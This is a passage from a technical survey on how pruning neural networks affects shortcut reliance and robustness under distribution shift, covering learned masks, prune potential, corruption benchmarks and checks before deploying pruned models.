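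To test the hypothesis, they used an "oracle" mask, again learned from images with random colours. They reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained them on the biased images. The oracle subnetwork beat the dense network by a wide margin on the test images and matched it on images like the training data. Random masks with the same overall sparsity stayed below 60% on the test images, close to the dense network's 58%, even when they also matched the oracle mask's sparsity in every layer. Removing weights was therefore not enough to reduce the network's reliance on colour.

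When Zhang and colleagues gave the oracle subnetwork new random weights, its advantage disappeared. The mask favoured digits only in combination with the initial weights of the network it came from. In another control, they changed which colour went with which digit before retraining the subnetworks. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the masks did more than remove responses to particular pairings.

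An engineer who had plenty of images without the shortcut could simply train on them, so the oracle has little practical use. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) applied the same design to the language model BERT, explicitly to explore the upper bound of what its subnetworks could do. For practical use, Zhang and colleagues proposed modular risk minimization, which learns the mask from the biased training images alone and then resets and retrains the subnetwork. They combined it with ordinary training and with three methods designed to find rules that hold across the two training sets:

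| Training method | Dense network | With learned mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.8% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 59.3% | 70.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 75.6% | 82.1% |
| Group DRO | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary training on images without the shortcut | 99.0% | – |

The gains were smaller on harder images. For objects pasted onto coloured backgrounds, the mask raised accuracy under ordinary training from 43.7% to 54.9%. For objects pasted onto photographs of scenes, it raised accuracy only from 37.3% to 39.4%, and this 2.1-point gain is smaller than the dense result's standard deviation of 2.7 points.

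*Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports an independent test in which the method failed. Each image had two parts, one containing a shortcut that perfectly predicted the label in the training data. The trained network ignored the other part completely, and its subnetworks did no better than chance once the shortcut was no longer informative. The paper's explanation is that the network had never learned the genuine feature, so it contained no useful subnetwork.

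### Why biased data can produce biased masks

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, analysed a linear model with one causal feature, which always equals the label (+1 or −1), and many shortcut features, each of which equals the label with probability *p*. Let π_c be the probability that the mask keeps the causal weight, πᵢ the probability that it keeps shortcut weight *i*, and αᵢ the size of that shortcut weight relative to the causal one. They proved that

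training error ≤ 2·exp(−2(π_c + (2*p* − 1)·Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (4Σ αᵢ² + 1)).

In the test data, each shortcut is right half the time, so 2*p* − 1 is zero and the shortcut term disappears. Keeping more shortcut weights therefore lowers the bound on training error but not the bound on test error, so a search that minimizes training error favors keeping them. The αᵢ shrink to zero with unlimited data and enough training, which removes the problem, but they stay positive with limited training on strongly biased data.

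Including more conflicting examples fixes this. If *p* is 0.95 and about 47% of the mixture is examples whose shortcuts all point the wrong way, the shortcuts become uninformative and the two bounds coincide.

The theorem compares upper limits on error rather than actual errors. The limit on test error never falls below 27%, even for a model with no shortcut weights, and masking out those weights does not change it. The theorem can therefore explain why a search might keep shortcuts, but not how many. In practice, masks learned from biased data have had mixed results. Modular risk minimization gained 15 points on coloured digits, but FFW, an older method designed for unbiased data, reduced test accuracy from 88.9% to an average of 80.6% when other researchers applied it to biased data.

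Park and colleagues turned the remedy into a pruning method. They train a network that is meant to rely on the shortcut, and when it misclassifies a training image, they treat that image as conflicting with the shortcut. They then learn a mask for a second network, giving the conflicting images extra weight. With 99.5% of the training images aligned, the method reached 93.4% accuracy on coloured digits, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a different kind of corruption for each class, it reached 35.9%, compared with 27.9%.

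### Bias In, Bias Out?

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, looked for less biased subnetworks without changing any weights or using an unbiased training set. Their method, BISE, uses structured pruning, with one switch for each neuron or convolutional filter. The network for BiasedMNIST has 531,210 weights but only 240 switches, so the search has less room to build a digit reader from scratch than it would with a switch for each weight.

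Each switch has a trainable number *m*, which starts at zero. Its filter stays on if *m* is zero or positive. The step from off to on has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximation based on a smooth curve that gets steeper every ten epochs.

The first is a reweighted classification loss. With *C* classes, each aligned image has weight 1/(*C*ρ) and each conflicting image has weight (*C* − 1)/(*C*(1 − ρ)). For ten classes and ρ = 0.99, these are about 0.1 and 90, so each conflicting image counts almost 900 times as much as an aligned one. Out of 100 images, the 99 aligned ones have a total weight of 10 and the conflicting one has a weight of 90. These are the same proportions as in the test set, where colour and digit match 10% of the time. The loss therefore removes the planted correlation, but it requires a colour label for every training image.

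The second part penalizes information about colour in the layer just before the final classifier. A small auxiliary classifier tries to predict the colour *b* from that layer. If its prediction is *b̂*, the penalty is the mutual information

*I*(*b̂*; *b*) = Σ *P*(*b̂*, *b*) · ln[*P*(*b̂*, *b*) / (*P*(*b̂*)·*P*(*b*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of predicted and true colours. For ten equally common colours, it is ln 10, or about 2.3, when the prediction is always right, and zero when the prediction is unrelated to the true colour. The auxiliary classifier keeps training while the mask changes, so that it continues to detect whatever colour information remains.

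The results on BiasedMNIST, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Share of aligned training images | Dense | BISE mask, weights unchanged | BISE mask, then fine-tuned | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% | 21% |
| 99.5% | 75.1% | 92.2% | 96.3% | 30% |
| 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 60.5% | 86% |

In the first three rows, most of the improvement came from switching off filters. The dense networks had learned to recognise digits but also responded to colour, and removing about a fifth to a third of their parameters made their predictions depend more on the digits. In the last row, the dense network did no better than guessing, and even FFW, which used unbiased data to find its mask, reached only 19.9%. As in *Agree to Disagree*, there may have been no subnetwork that recognised digits to extract.

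Results on other datasets varied. On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for predicting blond hair, accuracy rose from 76.5% to about 90% with 68% of the parameters removed. On the CIFAR-10 photographs with corruptions as shortcuts, the mask alone raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.4% when 95% of the images were aligned, but did not improve it when 99% or 99.5% were. Fine-tuning improved accuracy at every level.

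Two shortcuts at once were harder to remove. For digits with different background colours on the left and right, the mask raised average accuracy only from 58.2% to 60.3%. When both colours conflicted with the digit, accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.7%, still below chance. Fine-tuning raised that figure to 13.7%.

### Reweighting and group information

A comparison of the parts of BISE, at 99% aligned images, makes it possible to separate most of the effect of reweighting from the effect of sparsity:

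| Network | Ordinary loss | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 88.9% | Not reported |
| Learned mask, without the information penalty | 91.9% (6% sparse) | 96.0% (18.5% sparse) |
| Learned mask, with the information penalty | 91.1% (18.7% sparse) | 96.1% (21% sparse) |

A mask learned with the ordinary loss accounts for 3.0 points of the total 7.2-point gain, reweighting for another 4.1, and the information penalty for 0.1. The two masks with sparsities of 18.5% and 18.7% differ by almost five points in accuracy, so the choice of filters to remove matters much more than the number removed.

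The 3.0 points may also depend on information about the shortcut. De Moura Matos and colleagues used an unbiased validation set to choose among the masks that appeared during training. On BiasedMNIST, this selection made little difference to the full method, which scored 95.7% without it. But in a test on toxic online comments, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 80.4% with selection and 67.9% without it, compared with 59.6% for the dense model.

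The most important control is the missing entry, the dense network fine-tuned with the reweighted loss. If it did as well as the subnetwork, the mask would save computation but wouldn't be necessary for reducing reliance on colour. Other results suggest that sparsity is not necessary. A dense method that combines a balanced loss with contrastive learning, which trains the network to give related images similar internal representations, reached 98.1%, 97.7% and 97.3% at the first three levels of correlation, compared with 98.1%, 96.3% and 95.9% for fine-tuned BISE subnetworks. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) reports 68% without pruning when 99.9% of the training images are aligned, though its network and test set differ from those used for BISE.

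Group labels are not always necessary either. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a second CelebA network for one epoch, assuming it would learn the shortcut first, and used its predictions in place of gender labels. The resulting mask reached 87.5%. That figure covers only the three best seeds, so it probably overstates typical performance.

Zhang and colleagues' results are the best evidence that a mask can help even when training already uses group information. Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever training set has the higher loss, raised the dense network's accuracy by 20.5 points over ordinary training. A learned mask with ordinary training raised it by 15.2 points, and the mask and Group DRO together raised it by 27.8. The final retraining had the same number of steps as the dense training, so longer training in that stage can't explain the difference. But these figures are for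 coloured digits. On the photographs of scenes, the mask added less than 3 points to Group DRO.

### Domain-aware pruning

Outside experiments with planted shortcuts, engineers rarely have labels for shortcuts, but they may know where each training image came from. *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution (Student Abstract)*, by Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian, uses this information to encourage a network to keep only features useful in several training domains. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual weights.

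Their method freezes a trained ResNet-50 and learns a mask with one trainable number λ per weight, much as Zhang and colleagues did. It also calculates the gradient of the loss for each weight separately in every training domain. If the gradients have the same sign, all the domains would move the weight in the same direction, and the method treats it as useful across domains. For *K* domains, the sensitivity score is

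*S* = −(2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))) · Σ sign(*g*ₘ)·sign(*g*ₙ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of domains. The mask then uses λ − α*S* in place of λ, with α setting the strength of the adjustment. With three domains, *S* is −1 if all three signs agree and +1/3 if one differs. The method averages the scores over time because gradients from small batches are noisy.

The researchers tested the method on five collections of images from different domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each test they left one domain out of training. The differences between domains are natural, so nobody knows which shortcuts the dense network used.

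Average accuracy on the left-out domains was 65.7% for the dense networks, 65.9% at both 20% and 40% sparsity, 63.8% at 60% and 62.2% at 80%. These averages combine gains on some collections with losses on others. At 40% sparsity, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.9% on OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects, and fell from 54.2% to 51.1% on TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The paper describes its 20% sparse network as the best method on TerraIncognita, but its table gives that network 53.2%, a point below the dense one. It also reports two accuracies for the dense network on PACS, 85.7% and 84.4%, which differ by more than the average gain.

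Sazdar and colleagues also learned a mask with α set to zero, which removes the domain information. This made almost no difference at low sparsity, where the average gain over the dense networks occurred. Domain information helped only at higher sparsity, where it limited the loss of accuracy. So the small gains probably come from learning a mask on several domains at once, not from identifying domain-specific weights. The study has no control in which a dense network gets a similar amount of extra training.

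### Ordinary pruning and planted shortcuts

These studies show that some networks that rely on a shortcut contain subnetworks that rely on it less, and that a search with suitable data can find them, but they don't show that ordinary pruning does. De Moura Matos and colleagues compared BISE with two simpler methods, magnitude pruning and random pruning, on BiasedMNIST, removing whole filters without fine-tuning. Magnitude pruning did not beat the dense network at any sparsity, and random pruning quickly reduced accuracy. Pruning filters ranked by the numbers BISE had learned beat the dense network over a range of sparsities around the one BISE had chosen.

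Sazdar and colleagues found much the same when they removed individual weights. On PACS, magnitude pruning to 40% sparsity barely changed accuracy on unseen domains, which was 84.3% compared with 84.4% for the dense network. At 80% sparsity, accuracy was 46.9% with magnitude pruning and 86.0% with the domain-aware mask.

Whether magnitude pruning removes shortcuts may depend on how strongly they appear in the input. In Park and colleagues' linear model, 100 shortcut features each match the label 90% of the time. After one gradient step from zero, each shortcut weight is 0.8 times the causal weight. Together the shortcuts outweigh the causal feature, and the model classifies only about 54% of test examples correctly. If magnitude pruning then keeps the ten largest weights, the causal weight and nine shortcut weights remain. Test accuracy rises to about 75%, while training accuracy stays above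 99.9%.

If the shortcut features have twice the scale, perhaps because the colours are brighter, each shortcut weight becomes 1.6 times as large as the causal one. Magnitude pruning then removes the causal weight first, and test accuracy falls to 50%. As in the two-weight example, the scale of the features determines which preference remains after pruning.

The magnitude-pruned networks in both direct comparisons were not retrained, so a fall in accuracy could reflect general damage as much as reliance on a shortcut. The random masks that Zhang and colleagues retrained did about as well as the dense network, but engineers do not normally use random masks. A better test would apply iterative magnitude pruning to coloured digits, with several seeds and a dense network given the same amount of training, and report accuracy separately on aligned and conflicting images. Repeating it with brighter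 and duller colours would test the effect of scale, and retraining the final masks from new random weights would test whether any fall in accuracy remains after retraining.

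## Image benchmarks under distribution shift and what they mean for deployment

In experiments with planted shortcuts, the experimenter decides how the test images differ from the training images, but in deployment images can also differ in ways nobody planned, because of fog, sensor noise or an unusual viewpoint, for example. Corruption benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C imitate some of these changes by applying noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ordinary test photographs at five levels of severity. Natural-shift benchmarks use new photographs instead. CIFAR-10.1 is a second test set made in much the same way as CIFAR-10's, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

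### Prune potential

A network's prune potential is the greatest sparsity at which its error stays within a set margin of the dense network's error. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, introduced the measure. For test images of kind *D*, it is

*P*(*D*) = the greatest sparsity *s* for which *E*_D(pruned to *s*) − *E*_D(dense) ≤ δ,

where *E*_D is the error on those images and δ is the margin, which they set at 0.5 percentage points. Suppose a dense network has an error of 8% on ordinary images, and its pruned versions have errors of 8.1% at 50% sparsity, 8.4% at 80% and 9.2% at 90%. Of these sparsities, 80% is the greatest within the margin. In fog, the dense network's error is 15% and the pruned versions' errors are 15.4%, 16.3% and 18%, so the prune potential there is only 50%. An engineer who chose 80% sparsity from the ordinary test would accept an extra 1.3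 points of error in fog without knowing it.

Prune potential describes a network together with a pruning procedure, because a better procedure might reach a higher sparsity from the same starting point. Liebenwein and colleagues used four methods. Two removed individual weights, either by magnitude or by magnitude multiplied by the activity passing through the weight. The other two removed whole filters, using similar scores. After each round of pruning, they retrained the network for as long as the original training, with the same schedule of step sizes. They tested six architectures on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one network that labels every pixel of a picture, using corruptions of medium severity (level 3). With the two magnitude-based methods, the prune potentials were:

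| Network | What was pruned | Ordinary images | Corrupted images, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WideResNet-16-8, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| WideResNet-16-8, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 86.2% | 75.7% |
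| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The differences are larger when expressed as the percentage of weights kept. On ordinary images, VGG-16 and WideResNet-16-8 each needed only 2% of their weights to match their dense counterparts. On corrupted images, VGG-16 needed 19.1%, almost ten times as many, while WideResNet-16-8 needed only 4.3%. Because the two networks had the same prune potential on ordinary images, that measure could not be used to predict which would be more fragile.

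Prune potential also varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. For ResNet-20, it was close to zero with Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, while accuracy on JPEG-compressed images closely followed the ordinary curve. A network with a prune potential of 0% on four kinds of noise and 85% on fifteen other corruptions would average 67%, about the same as ResNet-20's average.

Part of the fall in prune potential may come from the fixed margin, δ. If pruning raised every error rate by a tenth, an error of 5% would rise to 5.5%, within the margin, but an error of 30% would rise to 33%, far outside it. Harder images would then have a lower prune potential even though pruning had the same relative effect on them. Liebenwein and colleagues found the same trends with other values of δ, but any margin in percentage points has this problem.

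A second measure, excess error, is the error on shifted images minus the error on ordinary ones. For ResNet-20, pruning individual weights raised the average excess error by up to about 2 points, and pruning filters raised it by up to about 3. The increases were larger at higher sparsity.

### Agreement with the dense parent under noise

Liebenwein and colleagues also tested whether pruned networks still compute roughly the same function as their parents. They added random noise to 1,000 test images, 100 times over, and counted how often each pruned network and its parent predicted the same class. As a baseline, they compared the parent with a dense network trained separately from a different random seed. The pruned networks matched their parents' predictions more often than the separate network did, though less often as sparsity increased. Differences in output probabilities followed a similar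 pattern.

In another experiment, they reduced each image to the 10% of pixels that mattered most to one network's answer and showed only these pixels to the other networks. Pixels chosen for the dense parent were usually enough for its pruned versions to answer confidently, but not for the separately trained network. At 98% sparsity, where ResNet-20 had lost accuracy, the pixels that mattered to the pruned network were no longer informative to any other network.

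A pruned network can agree with its parent more often than a reseeded network does and still be less robust, because the few answers it changes can be mostly for the worse. Suppose the parent classifies 700 of 1,000 noisy images correctly. The pruned network changes 60 answers, turning 35 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, so it gets 680 right. The reseeded network changes 200 answers, turning 80 right answers wrong and 80 wrong answers right, so it still gets 700 right. The pruned network agrees with the parent on 94% of the images and the reseeded network on only 80%, but only the pruned network's accuracy falls outside the half-point margin.

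### Augmentation during retraining

To test whether sparse networks lacked the capacity to handle corruption, Liebenwein and colleagues randomly applied one of nine corruptions, or none, to each image during both training and retraining. ResNet-20's prune potential on its training images was about 85%, whether it trained on ordinary photographs or the corrupted mixture. With roughly 15% of its weights, it could therefore learn the nine corruptions almost as well as the dense network did. A simple lack of capacity is thus unlikely to explain its fragility after ordinary training. Ordinary retraining probably settled on a solution that fitted clean images but tolerated noise less well.

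Augmentation helped less with corruptions left out of training. The accuracy curves became more stable, but for some held-out corruptions the prune potential was still much lower than on the training mixture, or varied widely between runs. Even so, the held-out corruptions partly resembled those used in training. Training included impulse and shot noise, for example, and the test included Gaussian and speckle noise. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses on corruptions that differ more from those in training.

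One possible explanation is that large networks get some of their robustness from the implicit bias of gradient descent, that pruning reduces this effect, and that data augmentation can replace it for known shifts. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not measure the implicit bias directly.

### Compressed networks that gain robustness

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argue that the losses come from unsuitable pruning methods or from networks that are too small to begin with. They compared six methods on five networks at sparsities of 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, with five runs of each combination. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested for average accuracy over 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

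Fine-tuning after pruning reduced robustness, as did pruning gradually during training, especially at high sparsity. Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding moderately improved accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. The largest gains on corrupted images came from edgepopup and biprop, which leave a network's random starting weights untrained and use the training data only to choose which to keep. (Biprop also restricts the weights to two values.) These networks were often more robust than the dense ones even when slightly less accurate on ordinary images, and larger architectures could lose more weights before the gains disappeared.

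Edgepopup and biprop don't start from a trained network, so the robustness of the networks they produce has to come from the random weights and the search for a mask. The results show that a very sparse network can be robust, but they don't show that pruning an existing dense model will make it robust.

Diffenderfer and colleagues tested which image details the networks were sensitive to by adding wave patterns of different frequencies to the test images. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. For an eight-layer convolutional network at 80% sparsity, edgepopup and biprop reduced errors at nearly every frequency, sometimes by 50 percentage points. Rewinding gave smaller improvements across much of the range. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning increased the error at more frequencies, by as much as 10 points. Edgepopup and biprop also gave different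 patterns when they removed the same fraction of weights from every layer than when they ranked weights across the whole network. Sparsity alone therefore did not determine which disturbances affected the networks.

Pruning also worked well with data augmentation. AugMix is an augmentation method that blends several altered versions of each image. A wide ResNet-18 pruned to 96% sparsity and trained with AugMix scored 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C, over 2 points higher than a dense ResNeXt-29 trained with AugMix. The two networks had different architectures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

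The paper's theory does not explain the gains. One theorem shows that a large enough random network very probably contains a sparse subnetwork that approximates any given dense network, and so could share its robustness. It does not show that training would find a more robust subnetwork. Another theorem bounds the loss from a shift by the distance between the augmented training images and the corrupted test images, but this bound is the same for every classifier, dense or sparse. Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why only some pruning methods improve robustness.

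### Dynamic sparse training under corruption

Dynamic sparse training regularly removes a network's smallest weights and adds new connections, either at random or where the gradient is largest. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, compared several such methods with ordinary training. Their summary covers nine combinations of network and benchmark, of which these are a selection:

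| Benchmark and network | Sparsity | Dense | Sparse, range over three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, VGG-16 | 40% | 73.32% | 73.32–73.64% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-34 | 40% | 51.65% | 51.78–52.56% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 10% | 38.38% | 38.64–38.72% |
| ImageNet-C, DeiT (a vision transformer) | 10% | 54.68% | 54.73–55.15% |
| Corrupted videos, I3D | 10% | 53.58% | 55.00–56.30% |

The gains were at most 1.1 points on images and between 1.4 and 2.7 points on videos. Wu and colleagues write that every sparse method beat dense training in all nine cases, but one method tied with it on CIFAR-10-C. Their summary doesn't include the variation between seeds, so the gains of a few tenths of a point could be noise. The sparsities are also modest. A network that is 10% sparse still has 90% of its weights, so these results are little evidence of how a network would perform after losing 90%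 of them.

The frequency tests are more informative about inductive bias. When Wu and colleagues removed fine detail from the test images, the sparse networks were consistently more accurate than the dense ones. When they removed the broad, low-frequency content instead, the two did about equally well. The sparse networks therefore seem to have relied less on fine detail, which would also explain why they gained most on noisy images. On this evidence, sparse training shifted a preference as well as raising average accuracy. (Frequency here describes the image, so this is not the spectral bias of the network's output.)

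### Do the findings conflict?

The studies differ in method, sparsity and outcome:

| Study | How the networks became sparse | Sparsity | Result on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liebenwein and colleagues | Repeated pruning, each time followed by the full training schedule | Up to about 98% | Often worse than dense, especially with noise |
| Diffenderfer and colleagues | Fine-tuning or gradual pruning | 50–95% | Worse, especially at high sparsity |
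| Diffenderfer and colleagues | Weight or learning-rate rewinding | 50–95% | Moderately better |
| Diffenderfer and colleagues | Selection among untrained random weights | 50–95% | Often much better |
| Wu and colleagues | Dynamic sparse training | 10–40% in the summary | Equal or slightly better |

The rewinding results seem to contradict the first row. Liebenwein and colleagues' retraining was also a form of learning-rate rewinding, and both studies combined it with magnitude pruning across the whole network on CIFAR-10 at overlapping sparsities, yet one found losses and the other gains. The results for dynamic sparse training and selection among random weights do not contradict the first row, because these methods produce sparse networks in a different way.

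The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. If pruning raises accuracy by 2 points on twelve corruptions and lowers it by 3 points on three kinds of noise, the average over all fifteen rises by 1 point. Diffenderfer and colleagues' measure would improve, while the prune potential for noise would be lower than that network's sparsity. Excess error can instead hide an improvement. At about 98% sparsity, pruned VGG-16's error on ordinary images was 1 point lower than its parent's. If its error on corrupted images had been only 0.3 points lower, its excess error would have been 0.7 points higher, even though it had improved on both.

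Network size may matter too, since the small ResNet-20 lost much more prune potential than the WideResNet. But VGG-16 has more weights than the WideResNet and also lost much more, so the number of weights isn't a sufficient explanation. The studies also used different sets of corruptions. Applying both measures to the same pruned networks, with each corruption reported separately, would settle much of the disagreement.

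Neither study seems to have given its dense baseline the extra training that the repeatedly pruned networks received. Removing about 15% of the remaining weights per round, it takes roughly twelve rounds to bring ResNet-20 to 85% sparsity, and each round is as long as the original training. A dense network trained for the same total time might have become more robust or less so.

A more recent study suggests that robustness depends on the type of solution the pruning objective favours, as well as the number of weights. *SAFE* (2025) prunes towards flat minima, solutions where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss. Its networks were more robust on CIFAR-10-C than those trained with ADMM, another method of training sparse networks. Because both methods produce sparse networks, the comparison doesn't show that a sparse network is as robust as its dense parent.

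### Natural shifts

A sparse network can outperform a dense one on artificially corrupted images and still do worse on new photographs. *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization* (2023) compared dense networks with sparse ones chosen before training. At one setting, a sparse ResNet-32 scored 1.61 points higher than its dense counterpart on corrupted images but 0.65 points lower on CIFAR-10.2, a set of new photographs. A deeper sparse ResNet-56 scored higher than its dense counterpart on both, by 3.73 and 1.75 points.

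Pruning can also make a network more resistant to deliberate attacks while making it less accurate under natural shifts. Sazdar and colleagues tested their learned masks with adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to pixels to cause errors. On unfamiliar kinds of pictures in OfficeHome, their 80% sparse network scored 62.2% without an attack, compared with 67.3% for the dense one. Under a mild attack, the sparse network scored 36.1% and the dense one 24.8%. An engineer who ran only one of these tests would miss either the gain or the loss from pruning.

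Sazdar and colleagues state that their method keeps over 98% of the dense networks' accuracy on unseen domains at 80% sparsity, but by their reported averages it keeps about 95%. On wildlife photographs from new locations, it keeps about 86%.

The effect of pruning also depended on how the dense parent was trained. Sazdar and colleagues applied their masks to networks trained with CORAL and MIRO, two methods for handling several domains. On OfficeHome at 80% sparsity, the CORAL network gained 1.6 points on unseen domains, while the MIRO network, which started out better, lost 5.6.

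Other kinds of compression can also produce differences that don't show up on images like the training data. *Later Is Better* (2026) studies vision transformers that save computation by reducing the number of image patches they process, without removing any weights. It compares two schedules that use equal computation, one that reduces patches evenly across the layers and one that makes more of the reduction in later layers. On images like the training data, the schedules differed by at most 0.24 points, and no difference was statistically significant. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, the later schedule was 1.24 to 2.60 points better across five networks.

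### Lower accuracy and changed preferences

A fall in accuracy on shifted images does not by itself show that an inductive bias has changed. Consider a dense network and two pruned versions with the same average accuracy on corrupted images:

| Test images | Dense | Pruned A | Pruned B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Noise | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Blur | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Weather | 70% | 66% | 70% |
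| Digital distortion | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Average of the four corruptions | 70% | 66% | 66% |

Network A has become less reliable in general. It may use the same features as the dense network but separate the classes by smaller margins, so any disturbance changes more of its predictions. Network B has a specific weakness. It may have come to depend on fine detail, which noise obscures, and that would be a shift in which features it prefers.

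The pattern suggests these explanations but does not prove them. A change in preference could also reduce accuracy on every corruption, for instance if the network came to rely on a feature that all four corruptions disturb. Noise may also be harder than blur at the same nominal severity, so a general weakness could appear first under noise. Testing at several severities reduces this problem because it allows comparisons at levels where the dense network has similar accuracy on each corruption.

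Wu and colleagues' frequency test would help distinguish between the explanations for B's sensitivity to noise. If B relies more on fine detail, it should lose more accuracy than the dense network when that detail is removed from clean images. If it loses no more accuracy than the dense network, some other change probably explains the sensitivity. This test also needs a seed baseline.

A change in a network's preference can also be an improvement, as it seems to have been with dynamic sparse training. Such a change may not show up in the average score if a gain on noise cancels a loss on blur.

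### A deployment case

Suppose a company wants to replace a dense image classifier with a pruned one. Both score 92% on familiar inputs, but 20% of the inputs in use are shifted, and on these the dense model scores 85% and the pruned one 80%. Their overall accuracies are

dense: 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 85% = 90.6%,

pruned: 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 80% = 89.6%.

Both models score 92% on the ordinary test, which contains only familiar inputs and so doesn't show how they differ on shifted ones. Out of 10,000 inputs in deployment, each model makes 640 mistakes on the 8,000 familiar ones. On the 2,000 shifted inputs, the dense model makes 300 mistakes and the pruned model makes 400, a third more. If the shifted inputs all come from one hospital or from nights with heavy fog, the extra mistakes will all occur there. If the share of shifted inputs later rises to 50%, the gap in overall accuracy grows from 1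 percentage point to 2.5.

Even a test with the right mixture of inputs could miss the difference in accuracy between the dense and pruned models. In a test of 1,000 images, 200 of them shifted, there might be 36 images that only the dense model gets right and 26 that only the pruned model gets right. The difference in accuracy would be 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 2.5. McNemar's test, which uses only the images that one model gets right and the other wrong, would give a *p*-value of about 0.25, so the gap could easily be chance.

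Now suppose all 1,000 images are shifted. The dense model correctly classifies 80 that the pruned model gets wrong, and the pruned model correctly classifies 30 that the dense model gets wrong. The dense model's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher, with an interval of about 3 to 7, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The number of images is the same as before, but the set no longer includes familiar images, on which the models perform equally well.

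### Checks before replacing a dense model

The case suggests the following checks:

1. Collect labelled images for each shift that the model is likely to meet, and run both models on the same images. Report each shift separately, and include familiar images as a control. *Later Is Better* does this with McNemar's test and by bootstrapping the difference between the models.
2. Test several sparsities, and choose one no higher than the lowest prune potential among the important shifts. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025), for example, covers pruning rates from 0% to 70% in steps of 10 points.
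3. Keep one whole family of shifts, such as every kind of noise, out of the augmentation, the choice of sparsity and any calibration data. The result on that family gives some idea of how the model handles a shift that nobody prepared for.
4. Train several seeds of the dense and pruned models, and give one dense model the same extra training and augmentation as the pruned one. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) includes an unpruned model with robust training among its baselines, which helps to separate the effect of that training from the effect of compression.
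5. Compare the pruned model with a smaller dense model that costs the same to run. If the smaller model is as accurate and more robust, there is little reason to prune.
6. Test the exact version that will run in the product. Engineers often store a pruned model's weights at lower precision as well, and a test of the pruned model alone would miss any further damage.

The checks should also cover rare examples and small groups, since a good average on a shifted test set can hide lower accuracy on them.

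If the pruned model fails only on certain shifts, the company could keep the dense model for those inputs. Diffenderfer and colleagues built a related system from several pruned networks, trained on images augmented in different ways. It compares the frequency content of each batch of 100 incoming images with that of each set of augmented training images, then uses the networks trained on the closest match. In the deployment case, suppose a detector sends 80% of shifted inputs and 5% of familiar ones to the dense model. If detection doesn't depend on how difficult an image is, accuracy rises from 80% to 84% on shifted inputs and to 90.4% overall, with the dense model handling a fifth of all inputs. But the company would have to keep both models available, and the detector could miss a new kind of shift.

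### The case for not pruning

Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning if unexpected shifts may occur in use. They recommend moderate pruning when the shifts are partly known, and pruning to the full extent only when training and pruning can account for all of them. Their results support this caution. On the ordinary test, ResNet-20 could safely lose about 85% of its weights, but with some kinds of noise it could lose almost none, a difference that testing without noise would not have revealed.

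Before deployment, an engineer can measure how much memory and computing time pruning saves, but not how much accuracy it loses on shifts she has not imagined. In the deployment case, pruning causes 100 extra mistakes per 10,000 inputs, so it is worthwhile only if the savings outweigh the harm from those mistakes. Nobody can calculate the number of extra mistakes without knowing how common and how severe the shifts will be.

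A dense model has no guarantee against unknown shifts either. In experiments by Diffenderfer and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, some sparse networks were more robust than dense ones, so keeping every weight is not always the safer choice. If a device is too small for the dense model, the realistic alternative to pruning is a small dense model, which may be more fragile than the pruned one. The savings from pruning can sometimes be used to improve robustness. Six networks at 95% sparsity have 30% as many weights as one dense network, and Diffenderfer and colleagues' best combination of six scored 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 91.24% for the best single pruned network they reported.

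The advice not to prune is therefore most convincing when the dense model is practical to run, mistakes are serious and the likely shifts are unknown. A medical scanner that will be used in hospitals with unfamiliar equipment may be such a case. A camera that sorts parts under fixed factory lighting probably isn't, because its engineers can photograph most of the conditions it will work in and test the pruned model on those images.

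## Evidence from pruned language models

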